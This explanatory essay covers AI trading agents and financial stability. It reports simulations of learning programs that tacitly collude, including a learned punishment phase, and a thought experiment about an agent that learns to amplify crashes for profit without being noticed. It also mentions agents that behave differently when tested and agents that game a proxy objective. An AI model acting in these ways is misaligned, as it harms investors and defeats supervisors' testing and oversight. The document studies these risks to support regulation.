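When few investors ignore news, the market maker moves the price so strongly in response to informed orders that informed traders have to keep their orders small anyway. The price then carries too little information about anyone's orders to reveal who is competing. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders could not sustain this kind of collusion under these conditions either.

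Dou and colleagues explain how programs with no foresight can learn it:

1. Early in training, most orders are random. Large orders do well against random opponents, so they get high Q values.
2. As random orders become rarer, all the programs send large orders at once. Profits fall, and the Q values of large orders fall with them.
3. An occasional random trial shows that small orders do better after rounds in which the price reacted only moderately to the news.
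4. When every program sends small orders in that situation, the price again reacts moderately, so the same situation comes back.
5. After a strong price reaction, large orders still have the highest Q, and all the programs switch to them for a while.

The last step works as a punishment for ceasing to cooperate, although nobody wrote a punishment rule into the programs. In the 1980s, economists described human cartels that work this way.

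### Collusion through a learning error

In noisier markets, or those with fewer investors who ignore news, the programs colluded by mistake. Suppose a small order always earns $5, while a large one earns $16 half of the time and loses $4 the other half, for an average of $6. A program with a learning rate of 0.2 that ignores future profits starts with a correct estimate of $6 for the large order. One loss lowers the estimate to 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = $4. The program then switches to small orders, and once it has stopped trying orders at random, it never corrects the estimate.

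A lucky start only delays the switch to small orders. One gain raises the program's estimate of the profit from large orders to $8, so it keeps sending them, but two losses in a row then bring the estimate below $5. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the program keeps sending large orders and seeing the results. Once losses push the estimate too low, the program stops sending large orders and gets no new results to correct it. If all the programs make this error, they all send small orders, which become more profitable than they would be in a competitive market.

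Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The two respond differently to changes in the market.

| | Collusion through prices | Collusion through a learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | More collusion | Hardly any |
| Whose money the programs mainly earn | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

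A reform that made prices less noisy could therefore reduce one kind of collusion and encourage the other.

### What the collusion experiments establish

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. His objection is strongest against the second mechanism, in which no program reacts to what the others do. The first is closer to the ordinary meaning of collusion, because each program holds back only as long as the price is consistent with the others doing the same. The label makes little difference to investors trading against these programs, but it matters in law. According to Dou and colleagues, antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and neither exists here.

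Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are a proof of concept. The experiments show that simple trading programs can learn to collude, but they do not measure how often real ones do. All the programs in a simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues think helps collusion but is not strictly necessary for it. They also accept that more advanced algorithms could break up collusion that depends on a learning error. The paper was still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, according to Dou's faculty page.

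They doubt that firms would upgrade, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This is the weakest part of their case, since a firm that upgrades first earns more until the others catch up, like the trader who buys 4,500 shares. To resist that temptation, managers would need the kind of restraint that the experiment was designed to exclude. Trading firms have spent heavily for decades to be slightly faster than their rivals.

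Learned collusion harms markets differently from a crash, by making them less liquid and prices less accurate. When the programs punish each other, they all trade more aggressively at once, but toward the asset's true value, so their orders correct the price. The indirect risk is that an unrelated large sale moves the price further in a less liquid market.

### A run on a fund

The same learning error can also lead programs to an outcome that hurts all of them. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their share now, for a certain payment of 1, or to stay. To pay those who leave, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, and those who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, staying pays

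2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. With θ at 0.6, for example, the payments are as follows.

| Other investors who redeem | Payment for staying | Payment for redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

An investor does better to stay if fewer than 20 others redeem, and to redeem if more than 20 do. If θ is below 0.5, an investor should redeem whatever the others do, and if it is above about 0.76 (0.77 in the paper), they should stay whatever the others do. Between those values, a full run and no run are both possible in theory.

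Thirty Q-learning programs trained for 500,000 rounds, in 25 separate runs. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above, so they counted as one trader in the formula. A sensible investor would do the same if they expected each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability.

Anand and colleagues then added default risk by having the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This did not change the average payment, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. The programs instead kept redeeming until θ reached roughly 0.85, well inside the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

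Psychologists and economists call the cause the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody redeems, and a program correctly estimates the value of staying at 1.6. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, five defaults in a row lower that estimate to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about one in 3,000, but over a long training run it is bound to happen to some program. That program then redeems, which makes staying slightly worse for the rest.

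Further tests support this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average unchanged, the programs stopped redeeming at a θ about 20 percentage points lower. A lower learning rate delayed the runs. When the fund could run out of cash, which made redeeming risky too, the programs redeemed even more.

A later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), contrasts this "lose-lose" outcome with collusion, from which the programs profit. Much as in the noisy markets of Dou and colleagues, a program errs by giving up on a risky choice after bad luck and never returning to it. Whether the programs profit or lose from this error depends on the game, so a firm can't predict the outcome from the learning algorithm alone.

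### Thirty copies of one language model

Anand and colleagues gave the same choice to a language model, DeepSeek's R1. They simulated each of the 30 investors with a separate request, using the same prompt each time and setting the model to answer as consistently as possible. Even so, the investors all made the same choice only when the right choice did not depend on the others. In the middle range, where it did, some stayed and some redeemed.

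The model's written reasoning suggests that its copies split at θ = 0.55 because they made different assumptions about what the others would do. Some expected the others to settle on staying, which is best for the group, and stayed. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, gave both choices equal odds or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between requests were apparently enough to change a copy's choice. Default risk made almost no difference because the copies calculated the average payment instead of learning from bad experiences.

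This disagreement prevents a full run when the fund is neither weak nor strong, but it also makes the outcome hard to predict. The disagreement disappeared when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All the copies then reasoned that everyone would redeem below some threshold, and at θ = 0.55 they split 16 to 14 only because their estimates differed.

More accurate data would have made the copies' decisions even more alike. Under the theory they followed, investors should redeem when their estimate of θ is below about 0.57. At θ = 0.55, around 70% of investors should redeem if estimates can be wrong by up to 0.05, but all of them should if estimates can be wrong by only 0.01. Firms that buy better data may therefore trade more alike, even though each makes a better decision.

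The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers removed the story about a fund and offered only "Action A" and "Action B", fewer copies redeemed. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made the model cautious when money is mentioned. If so, this caution affects every firm that uses the model for similar tasks, and firms would not see the shared influence if each compared only its own results.

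### Do different models reduce herding?

Anand and colleagues used a single language model and did not mix it with Q-learning programs, so their experiment can't show whether a variety of models would make runs less likely. They suggest further research on mixed populations.

Their review of earlier work includes several simulated markets with more varied traders. In 2025, Lopez-Lira published a framework that places language-model traders alongside value investors (who look for cheap shares), momentum traders (who follow recent trends) and market makers. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that a varied population of language-model investors produces price movements like those in real markets. In 2025, Bhagwat and colleagues gave a model different investor personas and found that the personas' disagreement about company news tracked unusual trading volume.

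These results show that language models can act as many different traders when given different roles. The researcher assigns those roles in a simulation, but firms in a real market choose their own, and if one role has been the most profitable for a few years, many firms may pick it. A realistic price chart from a simulation therefore doesn't show whether firms using AI would trade alike.

A better test would run the same market four times, with one model and one prompt, one model and many prompts, many models and one prompt, and many of both. The researcher would measure the correlation between the agents' trades in each run, including during a sharp fall in prices. If different prompts lowered the correlation as much as different models did, a shared supplier would be less of a worry.

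Project Logos, a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub, the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, may provide something close to this. BIS announced it on 4 June 2026 (*Project Logos*, 2026). Language-model agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. According to a project poster, they will also examine amplification under stress and test interventions.

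BIS lists the project as ongoing and gives no results on its page. The design suits slow episodes like August 2007 better than flash crashes because it covers portfolio allocation, not orders sent within milliseconds. The comparison with fixed rules is valuable because funds herded in 2007 without language models. If both kinds of manager herd equally under stress, their shared constraints are a more likely cause than the technology.

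### Could AI make traders more different?

PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports that the Bank, though mainly worried about herding, thinks AI could also reduce it by letting firms tailor strategies to each client. This is a reasonable expectation, but tailoring reduces herding only if it changes when clients trade or what they respond to. Suppose a cautious client holds 30% of her money in shares and a bold one holds 90%, and an AI adviser tells both to sell a third of their shares when volatility doubles. Both would sell at the same moment, even though their portfolios are very different.

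Competition gives firms a reason to differ, since a pattern that everyone exploits soon stops being profitable. In Meng and Chen's model, firms also have a reason to conform, because a manager who departs from what other firms do risks her reputation if it goes wrong. Meng and Chen also separate forecasting from execution, and claim that two funds with different forecasts do not crowd each other even if they use the same execution algorithm. The crash of 2010 suggests otherwise, because two algorithms that each sell a fixed share of market volume make each other sell faster, whatever the funds' reasons for selling.

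Experiments that gave programs different information had more encouraging results. In the fund experiment without default risk, Q-learning programs that received differing estimates of θ settled into partial redemptions instead of a full run. Varying the data may therefore reduce correlated behaviour more than varying the algorithms, at least among programs that learn by trial and error. Among language models, the differing estimates made the reasoning more uniform, and decisions differed only because of the errors in the data.

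### From toy markets to real ones

All of these experiments make simplifications that probably exaggerate the results. The fund programs learn only from the choice they made, so a program that has redeemed never learns what it would have earned by staying. An investor who has left a real fund can look up how it performed afterwards, and could use this to correct an exaggerated fear of defaults. A trader cannot as easily learn what a larger order would have earned, because the order itself would have changed the price.

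Training also takes a long time. An investor who decided once a trading day whether to leave a fund would need 2,000 years to complete 500,000 rounds. At one decision a second, the same number of rounds would fill about 21 US trading sessions, so a fast trading program could in principle learn while trading. But each program in the fund experiment acted at random about 100,000 times, and few firms would pay for that many random trades.

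Firms are therefore more likely to train programs on past prices or in simulators before using them. Past prices do not react to a program's orders, so a program that learns only from them cannot discover that others will hold back if it does. It could discover this in a simulator containing copies of itself. A real market also changes while a program is learning, and new competitors can enter it, but neither happens in these experiments.

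Direct evidence from live markets may take some time to appear. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, Breeden (2026) wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though she expected the risks to grow, possibly fast. The best-documented case of herding by quantitative traders is still that of August 2007, when the models were much simpler and people had chosen them.

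## What financial authorities monitor across the market

In August 2007, no quantitative fund could see how many others held the same shares. A public authority can collect and compare data from many firms, so it has a better chance of noticing when firms have become alike. But the data have to arrive soon enough to be useful, and the authority needs the power to act on them.

### Positions, trades and incidents

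Some of the most useful data are not about AI. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, hedge funds use a lot of borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market participants' accounts suggested that French yields rose partly because funds cut their borrowing. The gap between bid and ask prices for UK government bonds (gilts) stayed within its historical range. Authorities can use figures like these to identify similar positions, whether people, fixed rules or AI agents chose them.

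Trade records are more detailed, but UK firms have until the end of the next working day to report their trades to the FCA. The FCA is developing an AI agent to help it supervise about 9,000 small firms that file these reports, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Faster analysis would help with investigations, but the FCA can't use a report it receives the next day to stop a crash.

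The FCA also expects firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses. At Citigroup, a near-miss report might have drawn attention to the trader who closed a similar warning window 18 months before the 2022 crash. Herding, however, can happen without a failure at any firm, since every algorithm may be working as intended. Incident reports are best suited to harm within one firm, but the FCA's *Mills Review*, on AI in retail finance, argues that risk shifts from such harm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them.

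In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 countries, published a report on monitoring AI. The report's indicators cover how widely firms have adopted AI and how far they depend on the same suppliers. A survey in Britain a year later measured both.

### What the 2026 survey found about AI agents

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey. The percentages therefore represent fairly small numbers of firms.

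| Type of AI agent in use | Share of full respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 80% | 84 |
| Can act within set restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms have agents that support decisions under human control. Legal 500 and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) both report that 80% of firms have agents of any kind. The difference is probably small, because most agents only support human decisions. A firm can appear in several categories, for example if one of its agents drafts reports and another acts within limits.

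These figures combine all uses of agents, including coding and customer communications, so the 22% is not the share of firms with semi-independent trading agents. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

This supports the view that AI agents do little trading at present, but a count of firms is a poor measure of their effect on markets. In Japan, 55 firms did all the registered high-speed trading. Ten British firms with trading agents could likewise have a large effect or almost none, depending on how much they trade. The survey also found that firms use AI unevenly, with the ten largest respondents accounting for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. Better measures would be the share of order value that agents decide and how much an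 agent can trade before a person has to approve more.

The survey results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole industry. The share using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but the questions and the mix of respondents also changed. The survey covers only firms that the Bank or the FCA regulates. The Bank talks to other market participants, such as foreign hedge funds, to learn what they are doing, but these conversations don't produce comparable statistics.

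### Counting suppliers

The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers for 79%. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud supplier.

A top-three share doesn't show how evenly the three largest suppliers divide it. Suppose 23 small model suppliers have 2% of relationships each, and the largest three have the other 54%. If each of the three has 18%, two relationships picked at random will involve the same supplier about 11% of the time. If one has 50% and the other two have 2% each, the figure rises to 26%. The second market is much more exposed to a fault in one supplier's model, although the top-three share is the same.

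Firms that share a supplier do not necessarily trade alike. Two firms may use the same model to summarise emails, and neither may use it for trading. Firms with different suppliers may still sell at the same time because their risk limits are similar.

British authorities can oversee a supplier directly once the Treasury designates it a critical third party. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. Breeden wrote to the committee on 1 April that the Treasury had not yet designated any but was gathering evidence. Designation would address the risk of a supplier's service failing, but it was not designed for a working service that leads 30 firms to sell the same shares.

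### How the Bank of England's position changed

In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* set out how AI might endanger the financial system through its use in banks' and insurers' main decisions, its use in markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The Bank thought that firms' own risk management and the supervision of individual firms could help contain the danger from banks' and insurers' use of AI in their main decisions.

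That October, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time. The reporter Commons writes in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that if the Bank became worried, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. Hall thought the task was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected and whether the Bank had overlooked a risk.

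In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the description in her letter, citing the Bank's surveys, its meetings with firms and its guidance on managing models. The Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

The Bank of England had clearly been active, but most of the work Breeden listed was research, discussion or guidance that applies to models in general. In her letter, she promised action when justified but did not name a level of AI use that would justify it. Without such a threshold, it is hard to tell careful monitoring from waiting. Firms were content with the existing rules. At the Bank's roundtables in late 2025, most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though they would also bear the cost of such rules.

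Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, and acknowledged that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She wanted to know whether the financial system could observe and contain the behaviour of AI agents, as well as whether each firm could use its models properly. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that this was a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

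The formal reports changed more slowly. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) linked recent advances in AI mainly to cyber and operational risks. By November, the Bank also described recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents. The Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter. It wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority.

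The claim that present use poses no systemic risk fits the survey, but it could quickly become outdated. The survey takes place every two years, and Breeden cited evidence that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length would grow 64-fold between surveys. Completing longer software tasks doesn't necessarily make models better at trading, but firms could plausibly go from trials to wide use within those two years.

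Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers. The FCA has not asked for new powers over AI.

### Hall's two trading agents

*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) gives the most detailed argument that AI agents could destabilise markets. Hall, a former trader, described the speech as an extended thought experiment. He imagined two future agents based on deep neural networks. "Val" looks for assets whose price differs from their true value, and "Flo" predicts what other traders will do and trades ahead of them.

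Val makes markets more accurate at first. It processes more data than people can, earns more, and attracts investors' money, so human traders leave. Hall had seen this happen to traders who, like him, once raced to react to US employment figures. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, and firms borrow more to keep up their profits. This makes the market efficient in normal times but fragile when something unfamiliar happens. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that almost collapsed in 1998 after the Russian financial crisis.

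The argument depends on firms settling on one kind of model. Hall expected them to, because once every model can use all the readable data, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one. But a crowded strategy earns less, which gives firms a reason to look for another. Hall called his view an intuition and accepted that a market of AI traders might be as diverse as today's, or that AI might increase diversity at first and reduce it later. He also pointed out that similar stop-loss rules can make traders sell together even if their forecasts differ.

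Flo is more worrying because it could profit from instability. If Flo predicts that others will sell, it may sell an asset that is already cheap, pushing the price further from its true value. Hall feared that such an agent might learn to amplify shocks for profit, and that nobody would notice this tendency on ordinary days.

The multiplier shows when this would be profitable. Suppose Flo sells borrowed shares and its sales lower the price by 1%, so it receives on average 0.5% less than the starting price. Other traders react, and each fall causes a further fall g times as large. Flo then buys the shares back, which raises the price by 1%, and nobody else starts buying in the meantime.

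| g | Total fall | Average price at which Flo buys back | Flo's profit before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% below the start | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 1.2% below | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 4.5% below | 4% |

If nobody reacts, Flo loses its trading costs. It would also lose money if real buyers arrived before it had bought its shares back. The strategy is profitable only when others amplify the fall, so an agent tested in a calm market might show no sign of it. This supports Hall's proposal for stress tests that search for such hidden tendencies.

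Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns in Milan on 16 November about herding, collusion and self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets, according to CNA. He also feared that agents acting quickly for bank customers could accelerate bank runs.

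Days earlier, the Federal Reserve had reported that 87% of the contacts in its latest survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The contacts also had in mind cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in those companies' share prices, so the figure does not measure concern about trading agents alone. So far, the evidence of collusion comes mainly from simulations, and the officials' warnings do not add to it.

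### Testing many firms' agents together

Hall wanted firms to test their agents in simulated markets with other agents, and to keep testing them because an agent's behaviour can change. Joint tests can reveal what separate tests miss, such as the combined effect when all eight firms in the earlier example sell after a 4% fall.

The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario could serve as a starting point. It is a simulation with several rounds, in which market participants respond to a shock and then to what they learn about each other's actions. A firm that relies on people or fixed rules to make its decisions can say fairly well how it would respond, but one that relies on a learning agent may not know until it runs the agent.

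An authority could let firms connect their agents to a simulated market remotely, without handing over their code. The authority would still have to simulate all the other traders, including the buyers who eventually end a crash, and the result would depend heavily on when those buyers arrive. Twenty agents can be combined in more than a million ways, so the authority would have to choose which combinations to test. It might start with the largest agents and those that use the same model.

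Agents may also behave differently in a test, and Breeden cited evidence that some AI models do. Hall wanted to know whether an agent values compliance or merely avoids getting caught. A partial check is to replay a real episode of stress with the same agents and compare their simulated trades with their actual trades.

In the Bank's reply to the Treasury Committee, Breeden promised to work on including AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and to take account of AI in the Bank's wider stress testing. The reply did not commit the Bank to a joint test of firms' actual agents. The Bank and its partners are also studying herding in Project Logos, which uses the researchers' own agents. This research can show which designs are dangerous in principle, but a supervisor would still have to find out whether firms use them.

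### Putting public goals into an agent's objective

Breeden and Hall both considered changing what agents try to achieve. An agent could maximise

profit − λ × harm to the market,

where λ sets how much the harm counts. In the example of the eight firms, each owns €30 million of the same share and sells €15 million, lowering the price by 0.3%. This costs the other seven firms €630,000 on paper. With λ at 1, a firm's agent would sell only if it expected to avoid a loss of more than €630,000, or 4.2% of what it sells.

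An agent would struggle to calculate this because it doesn't know what the other firms own. Paper losses also overstate the harm, since whoever buys the shares gets them more cheaply. If the price is falling because the company is in trouble, the sale makes the price more accurate and the agent should not hold back. It would need to know why the price is falling, which human supervisors often can't tell at the time either.

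A simpler measure of harm would be easier to exploit. If the objective penalised wide spreads, a market-making agent could keep its spread narrow and offer to trade only tiny amounts. Hall warned more generally that an agent will pursue whatever measure it receives, even when the measure stops matching the real goal. Firms would also have a reason to set λ at zero, because an agent that ignores the harm earns more. An authority would therefore have to impose the objective on all firms and check that they complied.

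Hall's more practical suggestion was to train agents on regulators' rule books. The AI company Anthropic had reported in 2022 that training a language model on a written "constitution" made it less harmful. Similar training could discourage trading agents from spoofing and other manipulation that rules clearly forbid. It would do little to prevent herding, because selling at the same time as everyone else is usually legal.

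### Requiring different models

Anand and colleagues concluded from simulated fund runs that the type of AI is itself a source of instability. A regulator might therefore want firms to use a mixture of models, or might limit how many can rely on one supplier.

The formula for the effective number of traders gives an idea of the benefit. For the group of 100 firms in which 30 rent the same model, the number was about 10. It rises to 27 if the 30 firms are divided equally among three models whose trades are uncorrelated, but only to 15 if the three models' trades have a correlation of 0.5. Models trained on much the same text and price data could well make correlated trades, so a rule that only counts suppliers might achieve little.

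Under a quota, someone would also have to decide which firms could use the best model. A firm left with a worse one might lose its clients' money, and its mistakes could create new risks. Testing agents together to see whether they sell at the same time seems a better first step than a quota, because an authority could then concentrate on the firms and situations where the similarity is dangerous.

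### Who could stop the whole market

Breeden asked whether authorities need a way to restrict or halt trading across the market when malfunctioning AI sets off a collapse, much as a kill switch does inside one firm. Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, whatever the cause. Before using a switch aimed at AI agents, someone would have to establish that agents were responsible and identify their orders. EU rules require exchanges to be able to identify algorithmic orders, but this doesn't show whether an order came from a learning agent or a program with fixed rules.

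Stopping only the agents could make a fall worse. Suppose traders are trying to sell 1,000 contracts and there are bids for 1,000. If agents account for 400 of the sales and 600 of the bids, stopping them leaves 600 contracts for sale and bids for 400. Stopping the agents helps only if they account for more of the selling than of the buying, and that can change within seconds.

Stopping everyone avoids this problem but makes the switch another circuit breaker, and the difficult choice is when to use it. An alarm based on signs of AI herding would probably be wrong much more often than right, because serious disruptions are rare. A price threshold is cruder, but exchanges can calculate it immediately and everyone knows it in advance.

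Only an exchange could apply such a threshold within seconds, but each exchange has data on just its own orders. A public authority can combine data from several markets, but the process Hall describes, in which the Bank speaks first to firms and then to regulators, suits a risk that builds up over months. The most workable arrangement would probably be for authorities to agree on the conditions beforehand, exchanges to apply them automatically, and people to decide when to reopen.

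A supplier could in theory stop its customers' agents in every country at once by cutting off access to its model. But it wouldn't know the customers' positions, and the cutoff would leave many firms with half-finished hedges. It also couldn't stop agents that run on a firm's own computers. Giving a private company this power would be hard to justify unless a public authority decided when to use it.

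Every version of a trading halt is harder to apply across national borders. A hedge fund in New York might run an agent that trades bonds in London and futures in Chicago. British authorities could stop trading in London but could not close the Chicago exchange, and the agent might move its selling there. When sterling fell in 2016, the Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures, but the currency kept falling on other platforms. To halt trading in all connected markets, authorities in several countries would have to accept the same trigger, even on days when their own markets seemed calm.

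Breeden wants central banks and regulators to build this kind of cooperation before a crisis, through bodies such as the FSB and the G7. The FSB has since produced 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. These practices address how each institution uses AI, and Breeden did not say who would have the authority to stop a market.
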